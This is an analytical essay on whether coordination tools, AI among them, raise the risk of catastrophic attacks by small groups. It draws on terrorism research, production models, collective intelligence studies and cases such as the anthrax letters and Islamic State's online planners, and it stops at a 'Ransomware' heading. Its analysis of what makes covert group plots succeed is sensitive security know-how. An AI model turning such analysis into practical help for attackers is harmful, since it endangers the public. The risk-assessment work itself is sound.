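# How coordination tools change the risk of catastrophe from small groups

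## What the question is and where it comes from

Some terrorism researchers have long argued that technology lets smaller and smaller groups do more and more damage. For most of its history the argument was about weapons, but a newer version is about organisation. Messaging networks, online communities of experts, markets for small paid tasks and AI systems make it easier for people who barely know each other to act together. The question is whether that raises the chance that a small group causes a catastrophe.

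The argument behind the question begins with the idea that causing a catastrophe may take more skills than one person has. Somebody has to understand the relevant science, and somebody has to raise money, find equipment, run a project for months and keep it secret. Very few people can do all of that, and lacking even one of these skills is enough to stop someone working alone. The traditional solution was to build an organisation, which takes years and tends to attract attention. If scattered people can each supply one skill through a network, the scarcity of people who can do everything alone protects the rest of us less than it used to.

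This holds only if two things are true. First, the limit on the harm a group can do has to be its joint ability rather than the intelligence of its best member. Second, the tools have to work for strangers whose project is secret, difficult and criminal. Strangers often write software and encyclopedias together, but they can advertise for help, meet in person, and complain publicly if they are cheated, so their success is weak evidence that plotters could do the same.

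Some evidence points the other way. In *Organizing for Resistance*, Wong, Jung and Heger (2012) combined a case study of the Basque separatist group ETA with a statistical comparison of many groups, and found that more hierarchical groups could orchestrate lethal attacks more easily. A loose network of strangers has very little hierarchy. The attacks in their data were mostly far smaller than a catastrophe, so the finding doesn't settle the matter, but it is a reason not to assume that looser organisation makes a group more dangerous.

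### Terms

A **small actor** is an individual or a non-state group of up to a few hundred people, without a state's resources. Most terrorist groups are small actors. Phillips (2011), in *The Diseconomies of Terrorism*, called smallness the defining characteristic of the groups in the Global Terrorism Database, a large catalogue of attacks, and found no trend towards larger groups like the one among business firms. He attributes this to diseconomies of scale, meaning that beyond a modest size, the disadvantages of growth outweigh the benefits.

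A **loosely connected group** is a set of people who contribute to a shared goal with weak ties, little or no hierarchy, and often without knowing who the others are. The volunteers who correct street names on a free online map are one example. The staff of a family restaurant are a small group but not a loosely connected one, because they know each other well and somebody is in charge.

A **coordination tool** is any technology that reduces the time, money or risk involved in finding partners, exchanging knowledge, dividing work or acting at the same time. One example is the group chat in which parents arrange lifts to school. The postal service and the telephone also fit the definition, so coordination tools are old. The question is how much difference the recent reductions in time, money and risk make.

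**Group capability** is what a set of people can accomplish together, given their skills, organisation, money and equipment. Four neighbours, including an electrician and a bricklayer, might build a garage that none of them could build alone. If they have no money for bricks or stop speaking to each other, they can't build it, even though their skills are unchanged. A list of each member's skills can therefore badly overstate what the group can do.

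### Three scales of harm

"Catastrophe" here means harm far beyond ordinary terrorism, but professional definitions vary widely in how much harm they require. California's law on frontier AI models, as reproduced by FindLaw, sets "catastrophic risk" at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. Many ordinary bombings would reach that threshold, so three larger scales are more useful.

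OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities in its models, defines harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

Researchers who write about "global catastrophic risk" usually mean events that would kill at least millions of people. They would count a pandemic that killed ten million but not an earthquake that killed ten thousand.

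In a *collapse of civilisation*, institutions fail and do not recover for a very long time, if ever. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, notes that many specialists reserve "global catastrophic risk" for events that kill a substantial part of humanity and use "existential risk" for extinction or comparably lasting damage. Its own definition of a global catastrophic risk depends on whether an event could worsen humanity's long-term course, up to and including the end of industrial civilisation.

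Evidence about one of these scales does not carry over to the next. A small actor killed thousands in one morning on September 11, 2001, but no small actor has ever killed millions, so there are no cases to count at the larger scales. Thousands can die where people are crowded together in one place, but killing millions requires harm that spreads or repeats across many places, and collapse also requires that repair fails. The political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon (2002) pointed out in *The Rise of Complex Terrorism* that the September 11 attacks cost at least $30 billion directly but caused no catastrophic failure in American financial or communications networks, because many firms kept backup facilities elsewhere.

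Motive probably changes too. In *High Technology Terrorism and Surrogate War*, a paper for the research institute RAND, Brian Michael Jenkins (1975) argued that terrorists seldom aim to kill many people. Mass killing can bring a damaging backlash, and most terrorists have to live among the people they attack. He wrote this 26 years before September 11, so relying on it alone would be risky. But *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) makes a similar point about groups that depend on a local population for recruits and legitimacy. If both papers are right, the people who would want millions dead are a smaller and different group from those who commit ordinary attacks, so the number of ordinary attackers is a poor guide to how many people would want millions dead.

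### Expected harm

The standard way to break the risk down is a product of three factors, which Kempkey and colleagues apply to catastrophic terrorism:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The attempt rate is how often small actors try this kind of attack. The success rate is the probability that an attempt succeeds. Severity is how much harm a successful attack does. Multiplying the three gives the average harm per year.

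A coordination tool can change one factor without changing the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a region has ten attacks a year, one in ten succeeds, and each success kills 20 people. Then an online forum appears where would-be attackers find accomplices.

| Case | Attempts per year | Success rate | Deaths per success | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the forum | 10 | 10% | 20 | 20 |
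| The forum triples attempts | 30 | 10% | 20 | 60 |
| The same, but the newcomers are less able | 30 | 5% | 20 | 30 |

In the middle row, expected harm has tripled, which matters a great deal to people in the region. But no single attack is worse than before, so the region is no closer to a catastrophe at any of the three scales. In the last row, the forum draws in less skilled people, the average success rate halves, and much of the increase disappears. A tool that raises one factor may therefore lower another.

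One attempt per century to kill a million people, again with a one-in-ten chance of success, would add 1,000 expected deaths a year. That is far more than anything in the table, although in nearly every year such attempts would kill nobody. An average that mixes the two kinds of attack therefore hides the difference between them, and the formula is only informative when applied to one scale of harm at a time.

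*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a finer version that counts attempts per actor per year and gives each tactic that an attack requires its own probability of success. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), splits the attempt rate into the number of actors and the attempts each one makes. This split helps in thinking about coordination. If ten people who would each have acted alone form two groups, the number of actors falls from ten to two. The number of attempts may well fall too, but the success rate may rise because each group has more skills to draw on. Whether expected harm goes up or down depends on which change is larger.

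The companion paper also describes two limits of the method. First, its model treats each step of an attack as a success or a failure, so it leaves out partial successes that make recovery or a later step harder. Second, some kinds of attack have no baseline because nobody attempts them today. The number of actors and the attempts per actor are both zero, so a multiplier can't express the change when a tool first makes the attack possible. This second limit matters most at the scale of millions of deaths.

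The number of attempted attacks can rise quickly. Kempkey and colleagues cite counts of drone attacks by Mexican cartels, which carried out only five in 2020 but 107 the next year and 233 the year after that. In 2023 they carried out 260 by the end of June. These counts don't show how many attacks succeeded or how many people each one hurt, so they don't establish a trend in severity. By contrast, Kempkey and colleagues also note that bomb-making manuals have been freely available for decades without producing a surge in sophisticated attacks. They explain this by arguing that carrying out an attack was always the harder part.

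The paper judges that AI-enabled coordination between armed groups is unlikely to raise any of the three factors in the near term, but that there is a "realistic possibility" it will raise each of them later. The authors have low confidence in this judgment because they knew of no case in which AI had made possible a kind of coordination that was infeasible before. Their ratings cover only whether a factor goes up, not by how much.

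### Where the idea comes from

Jenkins stated the general worry clearly as early as 1975. He argued that new weapons, and new vulnerabilities in a society dependent on fragile technology, were giving "smaller and smaller groups" a growing power to disrupt and destroy. In his view, modern technology had helped terrorists most by giving them almost instant worldwide publicity through the news. He said little about group members using communications technology to work with each other.

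By the end of the 1990s that had changed. Tucker's *What is New about the New Terrorism and How Dangerous is It?* (2001) described a growing belief among some specialists that terrorism had taken on a new form. They saw the new terrorists as amateurs who worked in networks that relied on information technology, often formed temporary groups, and were more willing to kill. This is close to the loosely connected group defined above. Tucker reported the belief cautiously, writing that these features "reputedly" set the new terrorism apart from the old.

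Homer-Dixon published his essay in the magazine *Foreign Policy* a few months after September 11. It opens with an imagined attack on the American power grid by scattered teams and then names three technological advances behind the growing destructive power of small groups.

One is better weapons. Progress in materials, explosives and miniature electronics had made light weapons more accurate, more portable, cheaper and easier to use, so a small band raiding a village could kill many more people than a similar band could a few decades earlier. In the formula, this mainly raises severity.

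Another change is better communications and information processing. Groups could use satellite phones and the internet to gather resources and coordinate worldwide, move money, hide their messages, and look up technical information that used to be hard to get. Homer-Dixon observed that an ordinary laptop had roughly as much computing power as the whole US Defense Department had in the mid-1960s. These changes most directly affect the attempt rate and the success rate.

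The remaining advance is the growing opportunity to use civilian technology for destruction. Rich societies have many machines and materials that hold large amounts of energy or poison, and an attacker who can release or redirect them doesn't need to build a weapon of comparable power. The September 11 hijackers did this with airliners. This advance, too, mainly affects severity.

The question about coordination tools concerns communications and information processing. Better communication can make an attack more severe if it lets a group use a powerful weapon, or misuse a civilian technology, that none of its members could have managed alone. This is the step in the argument that most needs evidence, since communication does not by itself make an explosion larger or a disease more contagious. Severity also depends on the target. Homer-Dixon gave as much weight to the growing complexity of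 modern economies, and to their concentration of valuable things in a few places, as to the attackers' own power. A society with good backups suffers less harm from an attack, whatever tools the attackers had.

Later writers developed the organisational side further, including John Robb with his idea of open-source warfare and Vernor Vinge in the novel *Rainbows End*.

### What a tool can do

A coordination tool can affect the formula at several points. It can help people find partners they would never otherwise meet, which may lead someone to attempt an attack they had only wished for. It can help a group divide the work, so that no member needs every skill. It can pass on expertise, at least the part that words and pictures can convey, and spread a method among people who share a cause but take orders from nobody. It can also help keep a plan secret, although each partner it brings in might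 reveal it. AI systems can already do parts of several of these jobs, and people trying to prevent attacks can use the same tools.

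## Whether the group or its cleverest member limits the harm

Many people intuitively think the cleverest member sets the limit. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky turned this idea into a half-joking "law of mad science", in which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. He modelled it on Moore's law, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's 1965 prediction about the number of transistors on a chip. It is unclear where Yudkowsky first stated his law. Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* gives its date only as nearly twenty years after 1996, and people were arguing about it online by October 2015.

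If the law were literally true, the danger would grow rapidly even though the IQ needed to destroy the world would fall by only one point every 18 months. Test designers scale IQ so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. Suppose, for illustration, that destroying the world takes an IQ of 160 today. About one person in 32,000 scores that high, or roughly 250,000 people worldwide. Thirty years later the threshold would be 140, which about one person in 260 reaches. That is some 31 million people, about 120 times as many.

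Nobody has measured the rate, though. A forum post called *open problems in the law of mad science* restates the law as a fall of x points every y years, calls it "vague and imprecise", and asks what determines x and y. Its guess is that they depend mostly on economic growth. If so, the fall need not be steady.

A more basic objection is that most would-be attackers lack money, equipment, materials and practical skill rather than IQ. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy compares laboratory work to a trade that people learn almost by apprenticeship, and says that having the recipe doesn't mean you can bake a soufflé. The 2014 paper *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* quotes an earlier writer who imagined anyone of average IQ creating new organisms in a garage. It lists as a myth the idea that amateur biology will equip terrorists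 this way.

Yudkowsky (2006) had already answered a version of this objection in a draft chapter on AI and global risk. He responded to the view that intelligence is no match for a gun or for money by arguing that human intelligence produced both, and that social skill and persuasiveness also come from the brain. But he was comparing humans with other species. He put the whole range from village idiot to Einstein in a small dot on the scale from amoeba to human, and he warned readers not to confuse human intelligence in general with the differences that IQ tests measure. Guns and money are also the work of many people over many generations. His examples are therefore evidence for the power of joint ability at least as much as for that of individual brilliance, and they give little support to a law stated in IQ points.

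### The kind of task matters

The psychologist Ivan Steiner sorted group tasks by how members' contributions combine, which can make the disagreement more precise. The teaching notes *Task performance* explain what follows for each type.

In an **additive** task, the members' contributions add up. A group lifting a boat, for example, can lift more than its strongest member could alone.

In a **disjunctive** task, one member's right answer is enough. A group solving a riddle can do as well as its best member if the others recognise that she is right.

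In a **conjunctive** task, everyone has to succeed, so the group performs only as well as its weakest member. For example, climbers roped together move at the pace of the slowest.

A group's chance of success can depend heavily on whether one member's success is enough or every member must succeed. Suppose five people each have a 20% chance of succeeding, independently of each other. If one success is enough, the group's chance is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If all five must succeed, it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. Adding a sixth person with the same chance raises the first figure and lowers the second.

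Yudkowsky's law fits disjunctive tasks best. If destroying the world took just one brilliant idea, only the group's best mind would matter. A long project usually has some disjunctive parts, such as spotting the flaw in a plan, but the project as a whole is conjunctive because one missing skill is enough to stop it. The weakest-link problem is milder when members can divide the task, because each can take the part that suits them, and a larger group makes good matches more likely. Groups still often perform below their potential because they coordinate poorly and their members make less effort, a shortfall Steiner called "process loss".

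### The O-ring model

The economist Michael Kremer built a conjunctive task into a model of production in 1993. He named it after the O-rings, the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In his model, the value of what a firm produces is proportional to a product:

q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Each q is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well one worker performs one task. For a project that either works or fails, we can read each q as the probability that one step succeeds. If the steps are independent, the product of the q values is the probability that the whole project works.

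A competent generalist could do all ten steps of a hypothetical project alone, or ten specialists could do one each. But the specialists would have to hand work over to each other, and each of the nine handovers could also go wrong.

| Who does the work | Success per step | Success per handover | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generalist | 60% | none needed | 0.6% |
| Ten specialists, perfect handovers | 90% | 100% | 35% |
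| Ten specialists, good handovers | 90% | 90% | 14% |
| Ten specialists, poor handovers | 90% | 60% | 0.4% |

The specialists are much better than the generalist at every step, yet with poor handovers they do worse than he does. With good handovers they do more than twenty times better, although their ability is the same in the last two rows. This is the strongest theoretical reason to think that coordination tools could matter a lot, but the tools have to meet a demanding requirement, which is to make handovers reliable and not merely possible.

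The same arithmetic limits what one genius can contribute. If each of ten steps has a 50% chance of succeeding, the project has about a 0.1% chance. A genius who makes one step certain only raises this to 0.2%. If the other nine steps each have a 99% chance, the same improvement raises the project's chance from 46% to 91%. A skilled person contributes more when their colleagues are skilled too, which is why Kremer's model predicts that people of similar ability will work together. An expert who wanted to cause harm would then gain little by joining a crowd of amateurs. But plotters don't choose colleagues as freely as firms do, and an expert with extreme views may have nobody better to work with.

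A group is much more likely to succeed if it can retry failed steps. A step with a 50% chance of success has an 88% chance if the group can try it three times. A plan that needs ten such steps then has a 26% chance of success instead of 0.1%. Retries take money and time, so a rich and patient group can succeed with ordinary people. Retries help much less if a failed attempt alerts the police.

### What laboratory groups can tell us

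Psychologists have tried to test directly whether groups have an ability of their own. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor called g. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for the same pattern among groups in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*.

In one study, 40 groups of three worked for up to five hours on a range of tasks. In another, 152 groups of two to five people did the same set, which included puzzles, negotiations, moral decisions and brainstorming. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest. According to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, a 2025 paper that reviews this work, a single factor explained 43–44% of the variation between groups. This "collective intelligence" factor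 correlated at 0.52 with performance at computer checkers and 0.28 with performance on an architectural design task, but only 0.15 with the members' average intelligence. Groups scored higher when members were good at reading emotions and took roughly equal turns to speak.

If this is right, it strongly supports the view that a group's ability is largely separate from its members' ability. But other researchers have disputed both parts of the finding.

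Psychologists at the University of Edinburgh ran three studies with 312 people and found that members' IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. They found no benefit from equal turn-taking. *The Structure of Group Task Performance* (Crede and Howardson, 2017) re-examined the statistical case and argued that there wasn't yet enough evidence for a collective intelligence factor. *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (Woolley, Kim and Malone, 2018) defended the factor against this criticism. *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (Riedl and colleagues, 2021) pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It reported a robust factor and found that how a group worked together predicted it better than members' individual skill did.

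*g versus c*, a pair of meta-analyses from 2021, gathered 19 samples with 1,359 groups. Only seven of the samples came from researchers independent of Woolley and her co-authors. Worryingly, every attempt by Woolley's circle to reproduce the factor succeeded, while every independent attempt failed partly or completely. The original team may run the tests more skilfully, or some feature of its methods may produce the result. Some of the original team now favour a more complicated account. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) found that a model with three component factors, for memory, attention and reasoning, fitted the pooled data well.

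Members' intelligence appears to matter more than the 2010 paper suggested, but it is far from decisive. *High-performing teams*, a 2024 study, found no significant link between collective intelligence and any of the causes Woolley's team had proposed. It also cites earlier meta-analyses that found a correlation of 0.31 between members' average intelligence and group performance. That correlation explains about a tenth of the variation in performance, so organisation, motivation and luck could still matter a great deal.

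For loosely connected groups, it matters whether these findings hold when people meet only online. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* (2014) found that a single factor explained 49% of the variation among groups that met face to face and 41% among groups that communicated only by text. This suggests that whatever makes some groups better than others can persist when members communicate only by text. Barlow, in *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups*, disagrees that virtual groups necessarily have such a factor. He concludes that their performance depends more on the task and on how members communicate than on how intelligent the members are, which still favours the view that the group matters more than its cleverest member.

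I think most psychologists would concede that we can't learn much from these experiments about a project lasting years.

 

Most of the tests last an hour or two and involve two to six people who did not choose each other and are told exactly what to do. A comparison of 21 experiments found a general collective ability on well-structured tasks but not on ill-structured ones, and a plot is a very ill-structured task. Many participants are also university students, who differ less in ability than the general population, and this narrow range makes the correlation with individual ability look smaller than it is. Collective ability does predict some later performance. Among 49 teams of MBA students, it had a correlation of 0.30 with performance in a survival simulation a week later. But a week is still very short, and the students did not have to work under the fear of arrest, as plotters would.

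The history of state weapons programmes is closer to the case in question. Eukaryote Writes Blog reviews a book by the security scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on the biological weapons programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo. All produced little of military use, though several spent enormous sums. She blames poor organisation, including secrecy so tight that senior managers had to take their subordinates' results on trust. The reviewer had not checked the historical detail, and a handful of programmes can't establish a general rule. Still, these programmes had money and trained scientists, and management seems to have held them back more than a shortage of clever people did.

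### What the attack record shows

Data on real attacks avoid the artificiality of the laboratory, but nearly all of those attacks came nowhere near killing even thousands of people.

Asal and Rethemeyer (2008), in *The Nature of the Beast*, compared how many people terrorist organisations killed between 1998 and 2005. Larger organisations killed more, as did those that controlled territory and those with more connections to other organisations. Ideology also predicted the number of deaths, but state sponsorship and the organisation's age did not.

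The measure here is total deaths, which combines how often a group attacks with how many people each attack kills, so this is limited evidence that group capability drives harm. Clauset and Gleditsch (2012), in *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations*, separated the two, using attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2008. Organisations attacked more often as they grew and gained experience, but the severity of individual attacks did not change with size or experience. Large organisations killed more people because they attacked more often, and an attack by a small organisation was just as likely to be exceptionally deadly.

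In terms of the expected-harm formula, group size raised the attempt rate but did not change severity. This makes it harder to argue from the attack record that bigger or better-connected groups bring catastrophe closer. More attacks do mean more chances of an unusually bad one, but there is no sign in the record that growth alone leads a group to cause harm on a different scale.

A group's size is also partly a result of its success. Clauset and Gleditsch describe a feedback loop in which attacks help an organisation grow, and growth lets it attack more. We therefore can't use a simple correlation between size and deaths to estimate how much more harm a group would do if it suddenly gained 50 members through a website.

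Experience may matter over shorter periods. *Terrorist Attacks Escalate in Frequency and Fatalities Preceding Highly Lethal Attacks* examined the intervals between a group's deadliest attacks. Deaths per attack rose as the next very deadly attack approached and fell immediately after it. Groups may build up their abilities before a major attack, or they may go through periods of stronger motivation or weaker policing, which would produce the same pattern without any learning.

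Structure is a separate matter from size. Wong, Jung and Heger found that hierarchical groups could orchestrate lethal attacks more easily, which fits the O-ring arithmetic well, since somebody with authority can check the handovers. Asal and Rethemeyer's result on connections counted alliances between established organisations, each with its own leaders and members, so it isn't evidence on whether networks of anonymous strangers have an advantage over hierarchies.

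Brian Phillips (2017), in *Deadlier in the U.S.?*, found that attacks by groups were generally deadlier than those by lone attackers in a sample of developed countries, but not in the United States. He argues that strong counter-terrorism makes it hard for organisations to operate there, while a person acting alone is harder to detect. If he is right, groups can lose their advantage in skill where the police are good at finding them. Figures for deaths per attack also leave out plots that the police stopped, so they miss many of the cases in which having more members led to failure.

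### The anthrax letters

The anthrax letters posted in the United States in the autumn of 2001 are the case that best fits the individual view. They killed five people and made 17 others ill. In 2010 the FBI and the Department of Justice closed the investigation and concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious-disease research institute, had acted alone. Ivins had killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence against him.

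The scientific evidence against Ivins is weaker than the FBI's conclusion might suggest. In 2011 a committee of the National Academies reviewed the laboratory evidence at the FBI's request. It found that the genetic evidence was consistent with a link between the letters and a flask in Ivins's charge but did not prove one, and that science alone could not establish where the material came from. The committee did not assess the rest of the investigation or say whether Ivins was guilty.

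If the FBI was right, one person did something that no loosely connected group of amateurs has managed, which counts against the idea that dangerous projects always need a team. But his ability, unlike his intelligence, was hardly his own, because a large public institution had supplied his decades of training, specialised equipment and access to material. An insider can take much of an organisation's capability with him without recruiting anyone. He also doesn't have to hand work over to others, and he has no accomplice who might talk.

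The case supports the claim that a single expert can be dangerous when an organisation has already completed most of the steps that must all succeed. This claim is narrower than Yudkowsky's law. The case is also weak evidence about catastrophe, because five people died, far fewer than thousands.

### If organisation is the limit, states come first

If a group's collective capability limits the harm it can do, then states can do more harm than small groups. States have more money, more experts and more practice at running secret projects than any terrorist group.

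*MADness* (Vinge, 2013) ranks dangers to civilisation by likelihood multiplied by destructiveness, and puts war between great powers at the top for the coming decades. Vinge divides people into Makers, who build things, and Breakers, who vandalise them. Breakers are far fewer but have more leverage, so people reasonably fear that cheap weapons of mass destruction would let a small minority of them destroy civilisation. Vinge argues that anyone frightened by this should be terrified by nuclear planning between great powers. Under the doctrine of mutually assured destruction, hundreds of thousands of the ablest Makers, backed by the wealth of the richest societies, work on weapons that neither side could survive.

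Vinge worries mostly that states could stumble into catastrophe, whereas the worry about small actors is mostly that they would cause one deliberately. He accepts that a war fought with what states build would benefit nobody, and that American and Soviet leaders sincerely wanted to avoid one. But he argues that the twentieth century is the only test so far and that humanity survived it more by luck than by wisdom. Automated systems may also act faster than people can think.

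Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, put the comparison between many weak actors and a few strong ones into a mathematical model. Their subject is deliberate or accidental biological harm, but the structure is general. An event requires an actor to get through a chain of steps. Actors differ in "power", which follows a power law, meaning that weak actors are extremely common and strong ones very rare. An actor's chance at each step follows an S-shaped curve, so it stays near zero at low power, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near certainty. In outline, the expected number of events from actors at a given level of power is:

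number of such actors × (chance of success per step)ⁿ

where n is the number of steps. The number of actors falls as power rises, while the chance of success goes up. Which effect wins depends on n.

Suppose 10,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of success at each step, 10 strong actors each have a 90% chance, and everyone tries once.

| Steps required | Expected successes, weak actors | Expected successes, strong actors |
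|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 5.3 |

The weak actors cause nearly all of the harm when there are two steps but almost none when there are six, even though they outnumber the strong actors by a thousand to one. The full model behaves the same way. In *Who Should We Fear More*, a powerful actor is the likely culprit behind an event, but weaker actors quickly become the more likely culprits as the number of steps falls.

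Coordination tools can change this model in two ways. A tool that lets a group buy a finished component or service removes a step. A tool that lets weak actors combine their skills raises their chance of success at each step but leaves fewer separate actors. If the 10,000 weak actors formed 1,000 groups of ten, and each group had a 50% chance per step, their expected successes at six steps would rise from 0.01 to about 16, overtaking the strong actors. This is the most favourable calculation for the claim that coordination makes small actors dangerous, but it depends on a large jump in reliability that no experiment has shown for strangers working in secret.

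This result also depends on the steps being equally hard. Sandberg and Nelson found that when they are not, the hardest step limits an actor most. If the new groups' chance of success at one of the six steps stays at 0.1%, their expected successes fall from about 16 to 0.03. A tool that helps only with the easier steps would then make very little difference.

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that biology does contain a step of this kind. He estimates that one stage of development is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than those before it, because it depends on slow and expensive testing under real-world conditions. He thinks neither greater intelligence nor better biotechnology would remove the need for this testing, so only well-resourced actors who deliberately set out to do harm could cause a global biological catastrophe.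 He presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who he says found most of the danger among weak actors, although their abstract reports that result only for short chains. His estimate rests on theoretical argument, and he offers the model because empirical data on these capabilities are missing. If he has overestimated the difficulty of that stage, the case for discounting small actors becomes much weaker.

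## How strangers find each other and divide a job

People can pool their skills only after they find each other. For a crime that almost nobody wants to commit, finding the few others who would join may be the hardest step.

### The arithmetic of matching

As an invented example, suppose a project needs five different skills and someone can reach a billion people online. One in a million of them is willing to take part, and one in a hundred has each skill.

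That leaves 1,000 willing people, about 10 of whom have any given skill. The 1,000 almost certainly include at least one holder of every skill. But if having one skill makes a person no likelier to have another, the expected number of willing people with all five is:

1,000 × (1/100)⁵ = 0.0000001

That is one in ten million. The group can exist where the individual does not, if its members can find each other.

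Without a network, willing strangers probably can't find each other. Someone who can ask only the 1,000 people he knows has roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of knowing another willing person. The real chance is higher because friends tend to share opinions, but they also tend to share occupations, so they may all lack the same skills.

Training in one skill often brings others, so skills are not independent. Suppose that anyone with the first skill has a 50% chance of having the second, anyone with both has a 50% chance of having the third, and so on. The expected number of willing people with all five rises to about 0.6, so a capable loner is quite likely to exist and a network adds much less. If the chance is 20%, the expected number is 0.016, so a capable loner is unlikely but no longer almost impossible. A network adds most when the skills come from different fields, as engineering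 and fundraising do.

Skilled people may also be less willing than others, since they often have careers to lose. If they are only a tenth as likely to be willing, there is about one willing person with each skill instead of 10, and the chance that all five skills are present falls from near certainty to about 10%. The chance falls by the same amount if nine in ten willing people never reveal themselves where others could see.

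A recruiter who can reach willing people still has to recognise them. Suppose about a thousand people in a billion are willing, and he mistakes only one unwilling person in a thousand for a willing one. Among the billion, he would pick out about a million unwilling people, or about a thousand for every willing one. Most might ignore him, but any one could call the police.

### Ten balloons and five strangers

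The best measurements of how quickly a network can find something come from public contests. In 2009 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, placed ten red weather balloons at undisclosed locations across the United States and offered a cash prize to the first team to locate them all. A senior analyst at an American intelligence agency had called the task impossible by conventional methods. A team from MIT found all ten in 8 hours and 52 minutes.

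*Time Critical Social Mobilization* (Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues, 2010) explains how the team paid its helpers. It set aside $4,000 for each balloon. The finder received half of this, the person who had recruited the finder received half of the finder's share, and so on up the chain. If Ann recruited Ben, Ben recruited Chloe, Chloe recruited Dan, and Dan found a balloon, Dan would receive $2,000, Chloe $1,000, Ben $500 and Ann $250.

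| Person | Contribution | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Dan | found the balloon | $2,000 |
| Chloe | recruited Dan | $1,000 |
| Ben | recruited Chloe | $500 |
| Ann | recruited Ben | $250 |

The total is $3,750, and it never exceeds $4,000 however long the chain grows. An ordinary prize gives people a reason to keep quiet, because anyone they tell might win it instead. *Recruiting Hay to Find Needles* (2019) explains that this scheme weakened that reason. Chloe would still get $2,000 for a balloon she found herself, and telling Dan gave her a chance of another $1,000.

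The team recruited almost 4,400 people in about 36 hours, but the recruiting did not sustain itself. Each person brought in 0.8 others on average, and at that rate a chain dies out after about five people. The team reached thousands only because it had 845 separate chains. A secret project has no way to start that many chains.

Payment by results also invites fraud. A finder who invented a recruiter for himself could have collected $3,000 instead of $2,000. Pickard and colleagues found no one who had succeeded at this, perhaps because the contest ended too quickly. False sightings were a bigger problem. Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues (2020), in *Impossible by Conventional Means*, recall that the team filtered them out by inspecting photographs and comparing each balloon's claimed position with the location of the sender's IP address.

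In the US State Department's 2012 Tag Challenge, teams had under 12 hours to find and photograph five people in five American and European cities, using only a mug shot of each. The winning team found three. According to *Targeted Social Mobilisation in a Global Manhunt* (2013), about one message in three during the most urgent period went to a chosen recipient instead of to everyone the sender knew. People can therefore direct a request to somebody useful even when they are in a hurry. But saboteurs attacked the winning team's platform, and impostors used the team's name on social media.

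A criminal search would lack most of what made these searches work. Rutherford and colleagues list publicity and the backing of a prestigious institution among the features of a successful contest, and a plotter has to do without both. Helpers in the balloon hunt also risked nothing by joining, and a photograph could show whether a sighting was real. A plotter has no such proof that a stranger means what he says, and the stranger could be an undercover police officer.

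### Islamic State's online planners

Islamic State, the jihadist organisation that held large parts of Syria and Iraq in the mid-2010s, looked online for strangers willing to kill. Its members used social media and encrypted messages to contact sympathisers in the West. Some members chose targets and gave instructions, but more often they offered encouragement and introductions.

Seamus Hughes and Alexander Meleagrou-Hitchens, terrorism researchers at George Washington University, counted the American cases in *The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State's Virtual Entrepreneurs*, published by the Combating Terrorism Center in 2017. At least eight of the 38 plots and attacks inspired by Islamic State in the United States between March 2014 and March 2017, or 21%, involved contact with one of these planners. Six other cases, including attempts to travel to join the group, bring the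 total to 14 cases and 19 people. The share was higher in Europe, where a separate analysis they cite found online instruction in 19 of 38 plots and attacks between 2014 and October 2016.

None of the eight American plots killed an intended victim. Thirteen people took part in them. Prosecutors charged ten, and the other three died, two while attacking an event in Garland, Texas, and one when officers tried to arrest him. The planners did more damage in Europe, but many of their plots failed there too. Investigators think that one man, Rachid Kassim, organised over half of the 17 plots that French authorities foiled in 2016.

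Several plots failed because the plotters were matched with the wrong people. Emanuel Lutchman, a New Yorker in touch with a planner called Abu Sa'ad al-Sudani, prepared an attack for New Year's Eve 2015 with three accomplices, all of whom were working for the FBI. Al-Sudani also arranged for another recruit, Mohamed Jalloh, to receive $700 and introduced him to a possible helper in the United States, who was an FBI informant. Al-Sudani could easily reach people on another continent, but he had no good way of checking who they were.

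The planners may have raised the attempt rate. Munir Abdulkader of Ohio first wanted to travel to Syria, but the planner Junaid Hussain helped persuade him to plan an attack at home instead. It is hard to say how many of the other recruits would have acted anyway, because people who seek out a terrorist organisation are already unusual. There is less evidence that the planners increased severity. They supplied motivation, targets and advice, but did not bring together people with rare skills, and most recruits were meant to carry out simple attacks alone or with a friend.

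The recruits deferred to the planners as members of an organisation that held territory, so these groups were also not loosely connected in the full sense. Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens suggest that planners without such a base might lose credibility. Targeted strikes killed several of the best-known planners in 2015 and 2016. Planners were involved in six American plots in 2015 but only one known plot in 2016, though Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens caution that court proceedings could reveal more cases.

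### Ransomware

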